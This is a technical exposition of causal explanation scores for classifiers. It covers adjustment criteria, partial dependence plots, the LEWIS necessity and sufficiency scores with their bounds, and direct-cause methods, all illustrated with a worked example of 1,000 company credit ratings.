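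*Separators and Adjustment Sets in Causal Graphs* (2018) explains that the exact criterion, unlike the backdoor criterion, allows descendants of X as long as they don't block causal paths or open new biasing ones. This difference matters little in practice. *Adjustment Criteria in Causal Diagrams* (2012) proves that a valid adjustment set from which nothing can be dropped always satisfies the backdoor criterion too. So for a single feature, if any adjustment set works, some backdoor set works.

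For larger graphs, software can search for a suitable adjustment set. *A generalized back-door criterion* (2013) gives a test for whether one exists and constructs it if so. The test also covers graphs that leave some edges undirected or allow for hidden common causes, as graphs learned from data often do.

### A case that adjustment cannot solve

Now suppose capital raises sales, and the owner's business sense raises both. Capital then has the backdoor path capital ← business sense → sales → rating. Business sense is hidden, so only sales could block the path. But the backdoor criterion excludes descendants of capital, and sales is one, so no adjustment set satisfies the criterion.

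The table shows how much this matters. In both capital groups, going from low to high sales adds 40 percentage points to the share of high ratings, and in both sales groups, going from small to large capital adds 20. The contrast for capital is therefore

0.20 + 0.40 × (effect of capital on the chance of high sales).

If everyone had large capital, the 500 companies that already have it would keep their present sales, which are high for 400 of them. We don't know how many of the other 500 would have high sales, so the overall share could be anything from 40% to 90%. If everyone had small capital, the same reasoning gives a range from 10% to 60%. The effect of capital on sales therefore lies between −0.2 and 0.8, and the contrast between 0.12 and 0.52. No formula could narrow these ranges using the table alone, because every value in them is consistent with the same records. Adjusting for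 capital still gives the score for sales, which is 0.40.

When no backdoor set exists, Takahashi and colleagues use the raw share P(o | x) instead, which here would give 0.44. This amounts to assuming that the hidden cause has no effect. The fallback should seldom matter in their setting, because they assume independent noise variables, which rules out hidden common causes.

Sometimes another method works where adjustment fails. Suppose the hidden cause acts on X and the target but leaves Z alone, and X affects the target only through Z. Shpitser and colleagues give the solution, known as the front-door formula:

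P(o | do(x)) = Σ_z P(z | x) · Σ_x' P(o | z, x') · P(x'),

where x' runs over all values of X. The first factor is the effect of X on Z, which has no open backdoor path, and the inner sum is the effect of Z on the target, adjusted for X. For a classifier's prediction this situation is probably rare, because a hidden cause can reach the prediction only through an input, and the analyst usually has the inputs. It seems more relevant when the target is the real-world label.

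### How LEWIS adjusts, and what it does without a graph

Galhotra and colleagues require the adjustment set to satisfy the backdoor criterion relative to X and the classifier's inputs, rather than X and the prediction as in the textbook version. The classifier computes the prediction from its inputs, so a set that blocks every backdoor path from X to the inputs also blocks every backdoor path from X to the prediction. The user can therefore draw a graph of the features alone. In their loan example, the set {gender, age} satisfies the criterion when X is the repayment period.

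Taken literally, the condition is awkward because a member of the adjustment set is often an input itself. In the running example, with sales → capital, the analyst adjusts for sales, but holding sales fixed cannot block a path to sales. The sensible reading is that the set must block the paths to the remaining inputs. In the paper's discussion of recourse, Galhotra and colleagues avoid this difficulty by stating the criterion relative to the prediction.

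LEWIS can also score a feature within a context k, such as "applicants under 30." If C and the context variables together pass the test, and the classifier is monotone, then

Nesuf = Σ_c [P(o | x, c, k) − P(o | x', c, k)] · P(c | k).

This is the interventional contrast within the context k, but it requires that k contain no descendants of the feature. Galhotra and colleagues define an individual's scores by putting every other attribute into k, so k contains descendants whenever the feature influences other attributes. If capital raises sales, for example, including a company's sales in k changes the score for capital from 0.44 to 0.20. Individual scores for such features can still be useful, but they are closer to a direct effect than to the total effect in the global scores.

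Without a graph, LEWIS defaults to the raw share P(o | x, k). Galhotra and colleagues admit that the resulting scores are correlations, and that they have a causal meaning only if there is no confounding and the classifier is monotone. Takahashi and colleagues think the no-confounding assumption is likely to be false in practice.

Across all 1,000 companies, the default gives a score of 0.44 for capital and 0.52 for sales. If the true graph is sales → capital, the sales score is correct, but the capital score is more than twice its true value. If it is capital → sales, the capital score is correct and the sales score is too high. If a hidden common cause affects both features, both scores are too high. So when the two features are correlated, the default is correct for at most one of them under any of the three graphs.

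### Partial dependence plots

Many analysts adjust without knowing it when they make partial dependence plots. These plots, which Jerome Friedman introduced in 2001, show how a model's average output varies with one feature, X. Analysts compute them as Janzing and colleagues do, by setting X to the same value in every record and averaging the outputs. Zhao and Hastie noticed that this is the adjustment formula with all the other features as the adjustment set.

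The curve therefore shows the total effect if the other features satisfy the backdoor criterion, which requires, among other things, that none of them is a descendant of X. Zhao and Hastie thought this last condition reasonable for air pollution in the Boston data, since pollution is more likely a result of industry, traffic and location than a cause of them. Judging by the three models they trained, prices hardly respond to nitrogen oxides until the concentration reaches about 0.67 parts per 10 million, and then drop. They left open whether the drop is causal or comes from a confounder missing from the data.

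If some of the other features do respond to X, the plot shows a direct effect. Loftus, Bynum and Hansen (2023), in *Causal Dependence Plots*, prove that it then equals the natural direct effect on the prediction, with each case's other features at the values they actually had. They illustrate the difference with a model of parental income P, school funding F and graduates' starting salary S:

F := 2P³ + noise, S := F − P² + noise.

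Raising P from 0 to 1 raises F by 2 on average, so S rises by 2 − 1 = 1. With F held fixed, S falls by 1. If a predictor had learned the second equation exactly, its partial dependence plot would show only the fall, and a reader could conclude that having rich parents lowers a graduate's salary.

"Natural" can mean two things here. Loftus and colleagues keep the other features at their observed values for everyone, while Pearl's definition keeps them at the values they would have under the baseline x'. Zhao (2024), in *Causal Perspectives on “Visualizing the Effects of Predictor Variables”*, points out that for a feature with two values, Pearl's version has the same formula as the accumulated local effects plot, which averages the change only over cases that start at the baseline. Both definitions give 0.20 for capital in the running example, but they would differ if capital affected sales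 and the share of high ratings in the top group were 90% instead of 70%. Large capital would then add 20 points at low sales and 40 at high sales. The direct effect would be 0.30 averaged over all companies, half of which have high sales, and 0.24 averaged over companies with small capital, a fifth of which have high sales.

Partial dependence gives 0.20 for capital and 0.40 for sales under all three graphs. It is right exactly where the no-graph default is wrong. With only two features, an analyst who knows that capital drives sales could take capital's score from the default and sales' score from partial dependence. In a larger graph, many features have both causes and effects among the other features. The adjustment set for such a feature has to include its causes and leave out its effects, which neither method does.

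### Combinations that nobody has

The adjustment formula needs a rate P(o | x, c) for each value x that the analyst wants to compare, in every group c that occurs in the population. Real data often have no records for some combinations of x and c. Takahashi and colleagues cut each feature in their simulations into ten bins and drew 5,000 records. One adjustment variable gives 100 combinations and an average of 50 records in each. Two give 1,000 combinations and an average of 5 records, and three give 10,000 combinations, so at least half of them must have no records.

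The Shiga Bank data are larger, with 14,018 companies, but adjusting capital for employees, sales, and total liabilities and equity would again produce 10,000 cells, even before splitting by industry. The companies also aren't spread evenly across the cells. Probably very few are in both the bottom tenth by capital and the top tenth by sales.

An empty cell does no harm if no company at all has that c. Otherwise the formula contains a number that the data don't supply. Suppose that in the running example, with sales → capital, all 500 companies with high sales had large capital. Nobody would then know how the classifier rates companies with high sales and small capital. Call that share q. The contrast for capital becomes

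0.50 − (0.5 × 0.10 + 0.5 × q) = 0.45 − 0.5q,

which lies anywhere between 0.45 and −0.05. A correct graph and a valid adjustment set don't even settle the sign. Zhao lists this requirement, known as overlap or positivity, as a separate assumption behind partial dependence plots, alongside the absence of confounding.

The usual remedy is to fill the gaps with a regression. Galhotra and colleagues estimate their conditional probabilities by regressing the classifier's predictions on the features. In an empty cell, the estimate is then whatever the regression's functional form implies. A flexible model can also be wrong where data are scarce. When Loftus and colleagues trained a random forest on data from their salary example, its partial dependence on parental income rose in places where the true direct effect falls. A likely reason is that income and funding are so closely correlated in that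 example that the forest had hardly any cases with high income and low funding to learn from.

When the target is the prediction, the analyst can also run the classifier on a made-up company, such as one with high sales and small capital. The output is by definition the correct value of the target, even if it makes little sense as a forecast of repayment. But this is enough only if x and c specify all the classifier's inputs. If the classifier also uses the number of employees, the analyst has to guess how many employees such companies would have.

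A smaller adjustment set leaves fewer cells to fill, which is a good reason to look for one instead of adjusting for every allowed feature. Coarser bins also help, but they can leave some of the confounding in place. If "high sales" covers everything from 50 million yen to 5 billion, the companies in that group still differ widely in sales, and the larger ones probably have more capital.

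## Computing necessity and sufficiency scores

The refused applicant in the first section asked about their own case, and LEWIS has three scores for such questions. Galhotra and colleagues adapted them from measures used in research on legal and medical causation: the probability of necessity, the probability of sufficiency, and the probability of necessity and sufficiency.

Let O(x) be the decision that a case would get if someone set the feature X to x, and let x be a higher value than x'. Then

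Nec = P(O(x') = o' | x, o)

Suf = P(O(x) = o | x', o')

Nesuf = P(O(x) = o and O(x') = o').

If x is a good credit history and x' a poor one, a loan officer could read them to an applicant like this:

- Nec: "Your credit history is good and we approved you. How likely is it that we would have refused you if it had been poor?"
- Suf: "Your credit history is poor and we refused you. How likely is it that we would have approved you if it had been good?"
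- Nesuf: "We haven't seen your application yet. How likely is it that we would approve you with a good credit history and refuse you with a poor one?"

In LEWIS's running example, an approved applicant named Irrfan has a necessity score (Nec) of 53% for credit history, and Maeve has a sufficiency score (Suf) of 28% for the purpose of the loan.

### Why the do-operator is not enough

P(o' | do(x')) is the share of people who would be refused if everyone had x'. Nec concerns only people who actually have x and were approved. We can't add those facts to the do-expression as conditions, because under do(x') nobody has x, and conditioning on approval would select the people who would be approved with x' rather than those who were approved with x.

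Even a perfect experiment doesn't determine the scores. Suppose a bank randomly assigns loan terms of 24 or 48 months and approves half of the applicants in each group. If the term makes no difference to any applicant's approval, Nec is 0. If half of the applicants would be approved only with 24 months and the other half only with 48, Nec is 1. The approval rates are the same in both cases. Tian and Pearl (2013, originally 2000), in *Probabilities of Causation*, conclude that frequencies alone don't identify any of the three scores, even without confounding.

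Someone who knew all the structural equations could compute the scores by working out a person's possible noise values from their data, setting X to its new value, and running the equations forward. For the company in the first section, with capital of 8 million and sales of 26 million, the noise would be +2. Galhotra and colleagues assume that the user has only the graph, so they need another assumption and choose monotonicity.

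### From counterfactuals to frequencies

Their main result, Proposition 4.2, expresses all three scores in observed frequencies. It uses three premises:

- Consistency: setting X to the value it already has changes nothing. If X = x, then O(x) = O.
- Monotonicity: raising X from x' to x never turns a positive decision into a negative one.
- Conditional ignorability: among cases with the same values c of the adjustment set, those with X = x and those with X = x' would respond alike to any given value of X. This follows if the adjustment set satisfies the backdoor criterion.

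The 1,000 rated companies from the previous section illustrate the derivation of Nec, using the graph where sales affect capital. Of the 500 companies with large capital, 310 have a high rating and 190 have a low one.

1. By consistency, these are also the ratings the 500 companies would get if someone set their capital to large.
2. By monotonicity, none of the 190 would do better with small capital. If all 500 had small capital, the low ratings would therefore be those 190 plus the companies that lose a high rating:

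   P(O(x') = o' | x) = P(o' | x) + P(O(x') = o' and O = o | x).

3. By ignorability, a company with large capital would do as well with small capital as the companies that have small capital and the same sales. By consistency, we can observe how those do:

   P(O(x') = o' | x) = Σ_c P(o' | x', c) · P(c | x).

Of the 500 companies, 400 have high sales and 100 have low sales. With small capital, 50% of the companies with high sales and 90% of those with low sales get a low rating, so 200 + 90 = 290 companies would get a low rating. Subtracting the 190 that already have low ratings gives 290 − 190 = 100. Therefore, 100 of the 310 companies with high ratings would lose them, and Nec is 100/310 = 0.32.

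Combining the steps gives

Nec = [Σ_c P(o' | x', c) · P(c | x) − P(o' | x)] / P(o | x).

The same argument for the companies with small capital gives

Suf = [Σ_c P(o | x, c) · P(c | x') − P(o | x')] / P(o' | x').

Of those 500 companies, 90 have a high rating. If all 500 had large capital, 70% of the 100 with high sales and 30% of the 400 with low sales would have a high rating, for a total of 190. So 100 of the 410 companies with low ratings would get a high rating, and Suf is 100/410 = 0.24.

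Nesuf, the share of people whose decision depends on X, is simpler to compute. By monotonicity, everyone who gets a positive decision with x' also gets one with x, so Nesuf equals the interventional contrast P(o | do(x)) − P(o | do(x')), which is 0.20 here.

The three scores need different weights when averaging over c. Nec uses P(c | x), because it is about cases that have x. Suf uses P(c | x'), and Nesuf uses the population weights P(c). In the example, 80% of the companies with large capital have high sales, compared with 20% of those with small capital and 50% of all companies, so using the wrong weights can change the result a lot.

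Under the no-graph default, Nec is 1 − P(o | x')/P(o | x) = 1 − 0.18/0.62 = 0.71, Suf is 0.54 and Nesuf is 0.44. For the present graph, all three scores are more than double the correct values.

An error of that size could change the outcome of a lawsuit. Some American courts ask whether an exposure at least doubled the risk of a disease, as Zhang, Wang and Miao (2025) explain in *Statistical inference for the probability of necessity for causal attribution*. Without confounding, a doubled risk means that Nec is at least 50%, so the exposure more likely than not caused the plaintiff's illness. In the raw frequencies, large capital more than triples the chance of a high rating, so it would pass this test. With sales taken into account, about two thirds of companies with large capital and a high rating would have kept the rating without the capital, so Nec is only about one third.

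### What remains without monotonicity

Monotonicity must hold in every case. It seems plausible for savings, since a bank probably wouldn't refuse someone for having more. It's less plausible for age, because a lender may prefer 45-year-old applicants to those aged 25 or 75. For features with no natural order, such as the purpose of a loan, LEWIS infers an order by comparing the classifier's outputs. But even if furniture loans do better than car loans on average, some applicants may do worse with a furniture loan.

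Zhang and colleagues give an example where assuming monotonicity produces a badly wrong score. A treatment raises the frequency of an outcome from 10% to 40% in half the population and lowers it from 80% to 10% in the other half. Overall, the frequency falls from 45% to 25%, so the monotone formula gives a Nec of 1 − 0.45/0.25 = −0.8, which can't be a probability. In fact, at least 60% of the treated people who had the outcome would not have had it without the treatment.

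Tian and Pearl show that monotonicity also implies P(o | do(x')) ≤ P(o) ≤ P(o | do(x)), which can be tested. In the running example these values are 0.30, 0.40 and 0.50, so the inequality holds. This shows only that some monotone model fits the data, and non-monotone models may fit too.

If we drop the assumption, we can still bound the scores by counting. Of the 500 companies with large capital, 310 have a high rating now and 290 would have a low one with small capital. Nec is the share of the 310 that are also among the 290. The two groups have at least 310 + 290 − 500 = 100 companies in common and at most 290, so Nec lies between 100/310 = 0.32 and 290/310 = 0.94. Among the companies with small capital, 410 have a low rating now and 190 would have a high one with large capital, so Suf lies between 100/410 = 0.24 and 190/410 = 0.46.

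Galhotra and colleagues state such bounds in their Proposition 4.1. Leaving out the context, they are:

| Score | Lower bound (or 0, if larger) | Upper bound (or 1, if smaller) |
|---|---|---|
| Nec | [P(o, x) + P(o, x') − P(o \| do(x'))] / P(o, x) | [P(o' \| do(x')) − P(o', x')] / P(o, x) |
| Suf | [P(o', x) + P(o', x') − P(o' \| do(x))] / P(o', x') | [P(o \| do(x)) − P(o, x)] / P(o', x') |
| Nesuf | P(o \| do(x)) − P(o \| do(x')) | the smaller of P(o \| do(x)) and P(o' \| do(x')) |

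For Nesuf this gives 0.20 to 0.50. The upper bound is slightly loose, since the counts above allow at most 290 + 190 = 480 companies whose rating depends on capital, or 0.48. Tian and Pearl's bounds include an additional term that gives this tighter limit.

The intervals get narrower if we count separately within each sales group, an improvement that Zhang and colleagues credit to earlier work by Dawid and others. For example, only 30 companies with large capital and low sales have a high rating, so at most 30 can lose it. Among companies with large capital and high sales, at most 200 can lose it. This lowers the upper bound for Nec from 290/310 to 230/310.

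| Assumption, beyond the graph | Nec | Suf | Nesuf |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monotonicity | 0.32 | 0.24 | 0.20 |
| None, bounds from LEWIS | 0.32 to 0.94 | 0.24 to 0.46 | 0.20 to 0.50 |
| None, counting within sales groups | 0.32 to 0.74 | 0.24 to 0.41 | 0.20 to 0.40 |

The monotone scores are the lower ends of these intervals, so an analyst who doubts monotonicity can still report them as minimums. This makes LEWIS's advice to refused applicants safer than it looks. The system searches for the cheapest action whose Suf reaches some threshold α, and it turns the threshold into a required approval rate:

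P(o | new values, k) ≥ P(o | current values, k) + α · P(o' | current values, k),

where k stands for the applicant's other attributes, which the action must not affect. If the classifier approves 30% of similar applicants now and α is 0.9, the action has to raise the rate to 0.3 + 0.9 × 0.7 = 93%. If monotonicity fails, the true Suf can only be higher than 0.9.

If capital affects none of the other inputs, the analyst can compute Nec exactly by entering "small" for each of the 310 companies, running the classifier again and counting how many ratings drop. The same test on all 1,000 companies shows whether the classifier is monotone in capital. This doesn't work if capital raises sales, because the analyst would then have to know how much each company's sales would change. Nor does it work if the analyst has only records of past decisions.

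There are alternatives to monotonicity. Galhotra and Halpern (2024), in *Intervention and Conditioning in Causal Bayesian Networks*, assume that, once we know all the other causes of the outcome, what happens under x is independent of what happens under x'. Nec is then

Σ_c P(c | x, o) · P(o' | x', c),

where c now stands for those other causes. With sales as the only one, the formula gives 280/310 × 0.5 + 30/310 × 0.9 = 0.54. Suf is 0.35 and Nesuf 0.31. All three are inside the intervals but well above the monotone scores.

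This independence is hard to believe here, because the classifier has other inputs. A company with a spotless payment record probably gets a high rating with either amount of capital. Galhotra and Halpern say that the assumption suits cases where the analyst observes all the causes, but the output of a deterministic classifier is certain once all its inputs are known.

Monotonicity may suit real-world labels better, but it is hard to defend if identical borrowers can fare differently by pure luck. Some borrower will then by chance repay a 48-month loan and default on a 24-month one. *Probabilities of Causation in Nondeterministic Causal Models* (Watson and Beckers, 2026) makes this objection for any mechanism that stays random after all its causes are fixed. It shows that the assumption-free bounds still hold for such mechanisms and derives narrower ones for some cases, such as when no combination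 of hidden causes makes the outcome certain.

### A discrepancy between two papers

Takahashi and colleagues present the LEWIS scores with different formulas for Nec and Suf:

Nec = [P(o' | do(x')) − P(o' | x)] / P(o | x)

Suf = [P(o | do(x)) − P(o | x')] / P(o' | x').

The first term in each numerator differs from the one in LEWIS. For Nec, LEWIS uses the share of large-capital companies that would get a low rating if their capital were small, which is 58%. The formula above uses the share of all companies that would get a low rating with small capital, which is 70% because a smaller share of all companies have high sales. On the running example, the formulas above give a Nec of (0.70 − 0.38)/0.62 = 0.52 and a Suf of (0.50 − 0.18)/0.82 = 0.39, compared with 0.32 and 0.24 in LEWIS. The formula for Nesuf is the same in both papers.

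An identity that links the three scores shows which version is right. If X has only two values, everyone has either x or x'. The people whose decision depends on X in the favorable direction are then those with x who would lose a positive decision and those with x' who would gain one:

Nesuf = P(o, x) · Nec + P(o', x') · Suf.

This is Proposition 4.3 in LEWIS. It follows from the definitions and consistency, so it doesn't require monotonicity. If X has more than two values, people with the other values can add as much as 1 − P(x) − P(x') to Nesuf, and the equation becomes an inequality. Nesuf is 0.20 here. The LEWIS formulas satisfy the equation, with 0.31 × 0.32 + 0.41 × 0.24 = 0.20, but the formulas in Takahashi and colleagues give 0.31 × 0.52 + 0.41 × 0.39 = 0.32.

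To see when this happens, insert their formulas into the right side. The denominators cancel, and it becomes

P(x) · [P(o | x) − P(o | do(x'))] + P(x') · [P(o | do(x)) − P(o | x')].

Subtracting Nesuf = P(o | do(x)) − P(o | do(x')) and collecting terms leaves an excess of

P(x) · [P(o | x) − P(o | do(x))] + P(x') · [P(o | do(x')) − P(o | x')].

Both brackets are zero if there is no confounding. Otherwise the identity fails, unless the two terms cancel. In the example, the excess is 0.5 × 0.12 + 0.5 × 0.12 = 0.12, the difference between 0.32 and 0.20.

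The changed formulas can give positive scores to a feature that has no effect on the program's output. In the first section's example of 1,000 loan records, the program does not use the loan term. With x as 24 months and x' as 48, the changed formulas give a Nec of (0.45 − 0.30)/0.70 = 0.21 and a Suf of (0.55 − 0.40)/0.60 = 0.25. The LEWIS formulas give 0 for both.

There is a correct way to write Nec and Suf with interventional probabilities. For a feature with two values, and under monotonicity, Tian and Pearl prove that

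Nec = [P(o) − P(o | do(x'))] / P(o, x) and Suf = [P(o | do(x)) − P(o)] / P(o', x').

These compare the whole population under the intervention with the population as it is. In the example, they give 0.10/0.31 = 0.32 and 0.10/0.41 = 0.24, which confirms the earlier results by a different method.

The simulations in Takahashi and colleagues evaluate only Nesuf, so the slip doesn't affect them. But the paper also reports Nec and Suf for the Shiga Bank data. Industry type has no causes in the paper's graph, so the printed and corrected formulas agree for that feature. Industry type influences the other four features, and their reported scores may be wrong if the software used the formulas as printed.

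### Global scores, contexts and ordered classes

A feature with ten values has 45 pairs of values and therefore 45 scores of each kind. LEWIS uses the largest as the feature's global score, and Takahashi and colleagues use the largest Nesuf as their measure of importance. Under monotonicity, the largest Nesuf is always the one for the highest and lowest values. The global score for capital therefore describes a move from the bottom tenth of companies to the top tenth, which few companies will ever make. For a feature without a natural order, such as industry, it compares the best industry with the worst. Taking the maximum also favors features with many values, and in small samples it tends to select pairs whose estimated difference is large by chance.

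Nec and Suf can vary between contexts even where Nesuf doesn't. In the running example, Nesuf is 0.20 for companies with high sales and for companies with low sales, but the other scores differ:

| Context | Nec | Suf |
|---|---|---|
| High sales | 0.29 | 0.40 |
| Low sales | 0.67 | 0.22 |

Only 30% of companies with low sales and large capital have a high rating, and most of them need the capital to keep it. In data on German borrowers, Galhotra and colleagues found that raising a checking account balance from negative to more than 200 marks had a higher sufficiency score for older applicants than for younger ones. They suggest that younger applicants often lack the credit history they'd also need.

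A feature with no causal path to the prediction scores zero on all three measures (Proposition 4.4). Changing such a feature changes nobody's decision, so O(x) and O(x') are the same for everyone. But a zero score doesn't prove that there is no causal path, because the formulas can also return 0 for a feature that violates monotonicity by helping as many applicants as it harms. This matters to auditors because Galhotra and colleagues suggest using the scores to test for counterfactual fairness, which they equate with a Nec and Suf of zero for a protected attribute such as gender.

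When a classifier has more than two outputs and they have an order, LEWIS picks a threshold and treats every output at or above it as positive. Nec at the threshold o is the probability that the output would fall below o with x', given that it is at least o with x. Suppose 100 companies with large capital all have an A rating, and that with small capital, 30 of them would get a B and 10 would get a C. Then Nec is 0.40 at the threshold A and 0.10 at the threshold B.

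This works for ordered outputs such as credit grades, but not for unordered ones such as diagnoses. *Probabilities of Causation with Nonbinary Treatment and Effect* (2022) derives bounds for features and outcomes with more than two values. The right form of monotonicity is also less obvious with several grades, and *Bounds and Identification of Joint Probabilities of Potential Outcomes and Observed Variables* (2026) reviews versions of differing strength.

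### Which path was active

Urbaniak, Witty and colleagues (2026), in *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation*, criticize all such probabilities because they don't account for which causal path was active in the particular case. They imagine an Old Boys' Club Bank that checks the credit of 90% of men but only 20% of women, and rejects everyone it doesn't check. It accepts 5% of men who fail the check and 90% of women who pass it. Alice has bad credit, but the bank rejects her without checking it.

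With good credit, Alice would have had a chance of 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18. If she had been a man with bad credit, her chance would have been 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.045. So her credit gets four times the score of her gender, although the bank never looked at her credit. Urbaniak and colleagues propose changing a feature while holding fixed some facts of the actual case, such as that Alice didn't fail a check, and averaging over different choices of these facts. Their score ranks gender above credit, but it requires a full probabilistic model of the bank, while LEWIS needs only a graph and past records.

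One could also split the scores by path. *Mediation Analysis for Probabilities of Causation* (Kawakami and Tian, 2024) defines direct and indirect versions of Nesuf, and *Decomposition of Probabilities of Causation with Two Mediators* (Kawakami and Tian, 2025) extends this to two intermediate variables. These versions show how much of a feature's influence runs through each path across a population, but not which path decided Alice's case.

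The bank can solve part of the problem by recording whom it checks. Credit doesn't influence whether the bank checks an applicant, so an analyst scoring credit can add "not checked" to the context. Credit then gets a score of 0, because the bank rejects unchecked applicants whatever their credit, while gender keeps a score between 0.04 and 0.05.

The criticism is harder to answer for a stricter version of the bank, which rejects all women without checking them and rejects every man who fails the check. Alice's gender and credit then both get a score of 0, since changing either one alone would not have got her the loan. These scores are accurate as advice, but they would be a strange explanation to give Alice, whom the bank rejected for being a woman.

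## Assuming that the target causes none of the other variables

The calculations so far used a complete causal graph. Someone who can't draw one may still be confident that the target causes none of the other variables (the sink assumption). This assumption also excludes indirect effects of the target, such as disease → weight loss → blood pressure. It allows any arrows among the features and doesn't require every feature to affect the target.

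The assumption holds by construction when the target is the classifier's prediction, so it needs evidence mainly when the target is the real-world label. It still leaves many possible graphs. Three variables can form 25 directed acyclic graphs, and a given variable causes neither of the others in 12 of them. The five features and target in the Shiga Bank data can form 3,781,503 graphs, and the assumption leaves 936,992, about a quarter.

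### Five small graphs

Takahashi and colleagues arrived at the assumption through a simulation. They generated data from five graphs with two features, X and Z, and a label Y. They then trained CatBoost, a classifier that combines many decision trees, to predict the label, and computed Nesuf for its predictions. Each run had 5,000 records, with noise drawn uniformly between 0 and 1 and each feature cut into ten bins. They repeated this 100 times, with linear and with quadratic equations, and got these mean scores:

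| Graph | X, linear | Z, linear | X, quadratic | Z, quadratic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collider: X → Y ← Z | 0.367 | 0.999 | 0.377 | 0.945 |
| Chain: X → Z → Y | 0.498 | 0.999 | 0.556 | 0.999 |
| Confounding: X → Z → Y and X → Y | 0.999 | 0.325 | 0.999 | 0.949 |
| Independence: Z → Y, X unrelated to Y | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Fork: X ← Z → Y | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The first lesson Takahashi and colleagues drew from the linear results is that, among direct causes of the target, those more strongly correlated with it matter more. In the collider graph, Z's correlation with Y is 0.81 and X's is 0.48, and Z gets the higher score. The rule holds in this graph because X and Z are unrelated, so neither has a backdoor path to Y. When features share causes, part of each correlation may come from confounding.

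The second lesson is that a feature that can't affect the target should score zero. X scores 0 in both the independence graph and the fork, and in both graphs no causal path leads from X to the target, Y. Takahashi and colleagues attribute the zeros to X being independent of Y, but that is true only in the independence graph. In the fork, Z drives both X and Y, so the two are correlated.

In the simulation, the label is a sink in all five graphs, but the score of X ranges from 0 to 0.999 depending on the graph. Knowing only that the target is a sink therefore does little to determine the score.

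### From neighbors to direct causes

The assumption does settle which variables affect the target directly, at least when there are no hidden common causes. Two variables are neighbors if an arrow joins them in either direction. Analysts can identify neighbors from data if they assume faithfulness, which means that every independence in the data comes from the structure of the graph and none from effects that happen to cancel. Two variables are then neighbors exactly when they stay dependent whatever other variables the analyst holds fixed. The direction of the arrow is harder to find, because several graphs usually imply the same independences. But if the target causes none of the other variables, every arrow that touches it points into it, so all its neighbors are its parents.

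Loranchet and Assaad (2025), in *Local Markov Equivalence for PC-style Local Causal Discovery*, work with a graph that leaves an edge undirected wherever the data fit both directions. They cite a theorem that such a graph determines the controlled direct effect of a feature on the target if and only if no undirected edge touches the target. Assuming that the target causes none of the other variables guarantees this condition, because every edge touching the target must then point into it. The edges among the features can remain undirected.

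Li, Tran and colleagues (2022), in *Explanatory causal effects for model agnostic explanations*, built an explanation score on this fact. They imagine an ideal experiment that sets a feature Xᵢ to 1 or 0 while holding all other features at chosen values x'. The explanatory causal effect is

P(y | do(Xᵢ=1), do(x')) − P(y | do(Xᵢ=0), do(x')),

where y is the positive value of the target, in their case the classifier's prediction. Their Theorem 1 states that if Xᵢ is a parent of the target, this equals

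P(y | Xᵢ=1, p') − P(y | Xᵢ=0, p'),

where p' stands for the values that x' gives to the target's other parents. If Xᵢ isn't a parent, the effect is 0.

Besides the sink assumption and faithfulness, the theorem requires that there are no hidden common causes and that the Markov condition holds, which means that a variable is independent of everything it doesn't affect once its parents are fixed. The proof has two parts:

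1. Suppose Xᵢ isn't a parent. The experiment holds all parents of the target fixed, and by the Markov condition nothing else then makes a difference, because a sink has no descendants. The effect is therefore 0.
2. Suppose Xᵢ is a parent. With the other parents fixed, no backdoor path from Xᵢ to the target stays open, so setting Xᵢ to a value has the same result as observing it at that value. The same argument applies to each of the other parents in turn, until no do-expression is left.

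For the 1,000 rated companies, the direct effects are 0.20 for capital and 0.40 for sales whether capital affects sales or the reverse, so an analyst can report them without knowing which is true.

Finding only the parents is also much easier than finding the whole graph. Li and colleagues note that the computation needed grows faster than exponentially with the number of variables when searching for a complete graph, but only polynomially when finding one variable's neighbors. They add that neighbor searches have worked on data sets with several thousand variables.

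Their experiments provide little evidence about whether the scores are right. They explained random forests trained on census incomes, German loans and mushrooms, and compared their most important single features with those from permutation importance, which measures how much shuffling a feature's values worsens a model's performance. The two methods agreed on four of five features for incomes, three of five for loans and three of four for mushrooms. But permutation importance isn't a causal measure, so agreement with it can't confirm a causal score. Since the target was the forest's prediction, they could have tested the scores better by changing one input at a time, running the forest again and comparing the results with their estimates.

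Li and colleagues also look for combined causes, which are combinations of features that aren't individually parents of the target but together affect it when the parents are fixed. In the census data, they report one for American women who weren't self-employed. Under the premises of their theorem, no such combination can exist, because fixing the parents makes the target independent of all the other features jointly. If one is found, the search has probably missed a parent. This can happen when two features matter only together, so that each looks irrelevant on its own and faithfulness fails.

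### Reading direct causes off a trained model

In *Linking Model Intervention to Causal Interpretation in Model Explanation*, Cheng, Xu and colleagues (2024) use the same assumption to infer real-world causes from a classifier's behavior. They define a feature's average model intervention effect (AMIE) as the average change in the model's predicted probability when an analyst switches the feature from 0 to 1 in each record and leaves the other features unchanged. A partial dependence plot shows the same contrast. They ask when a nonzero AMIE means that the feature directly causes the real-world label.

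By their Theorem 1, it does so exactly when four conditions hold: the data are faithful to the graph, the model has learned the true probabilities P(Y | X) precisely, there are no unobserved variables, and no feature is a descendant of the label. Checking the last condition means comparing each of the m features with the label, which takes m judgments, whereas a complete graph takes about m²/2. The judgments may also be easier. In an example with genes and a protein they produce, any biologist knows that the genes' activity causes the protein, but few know how the genes affect one another.

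The theorem is correct that a feature has an AMIE of 0 if it isn't a direct cause. No arrow joins such a feature to the label, so the two are independent when all other features are fixed. The proof of the converse, that every direct cause has a nonzero AMIE, is incomplete. It shows that changing a direct cause must change the model's output for some records, but changes in opposite directions can cancel in the average.

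Suppose large capital raises the share of companies that repay from 50% to 90% among those with high sales and lowers it from 50% to 10% among those with low sales. Half of the companies have high sales, so the AMIE is 0.5 × 0.4 − 0.5 × 0.4 = 0, although capital directly affects repayment in both groups. If capital and sales are distributed as in the running example, 74% of companies with large capital repay, compared with 50% of the others, and no two of capital, sales and repayment are independent, whether or not the third is fixed. Faithfulness therefore doesn't exclude this case. Monotonicity would, but Cheng and colleagues don't assume monotonicity.

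To test the theorem, they generated data from random graphs with 40, 60 or 80 variables, and trained logistic regressions and random forests on 10,000 records each. They then compared the features with nonzero AMIEs to the true direct causes. In the densest graphs with 60 variables, their measure of agreement was 93% for logistic regression and 94% for random forests. As printed, the measure divides the union of the two sets by the number of true causes, which can't give less than 100%. They presumably meant the intersection, in which case the figures are the share of true causes that the method found and don't account for features it wrongly added.

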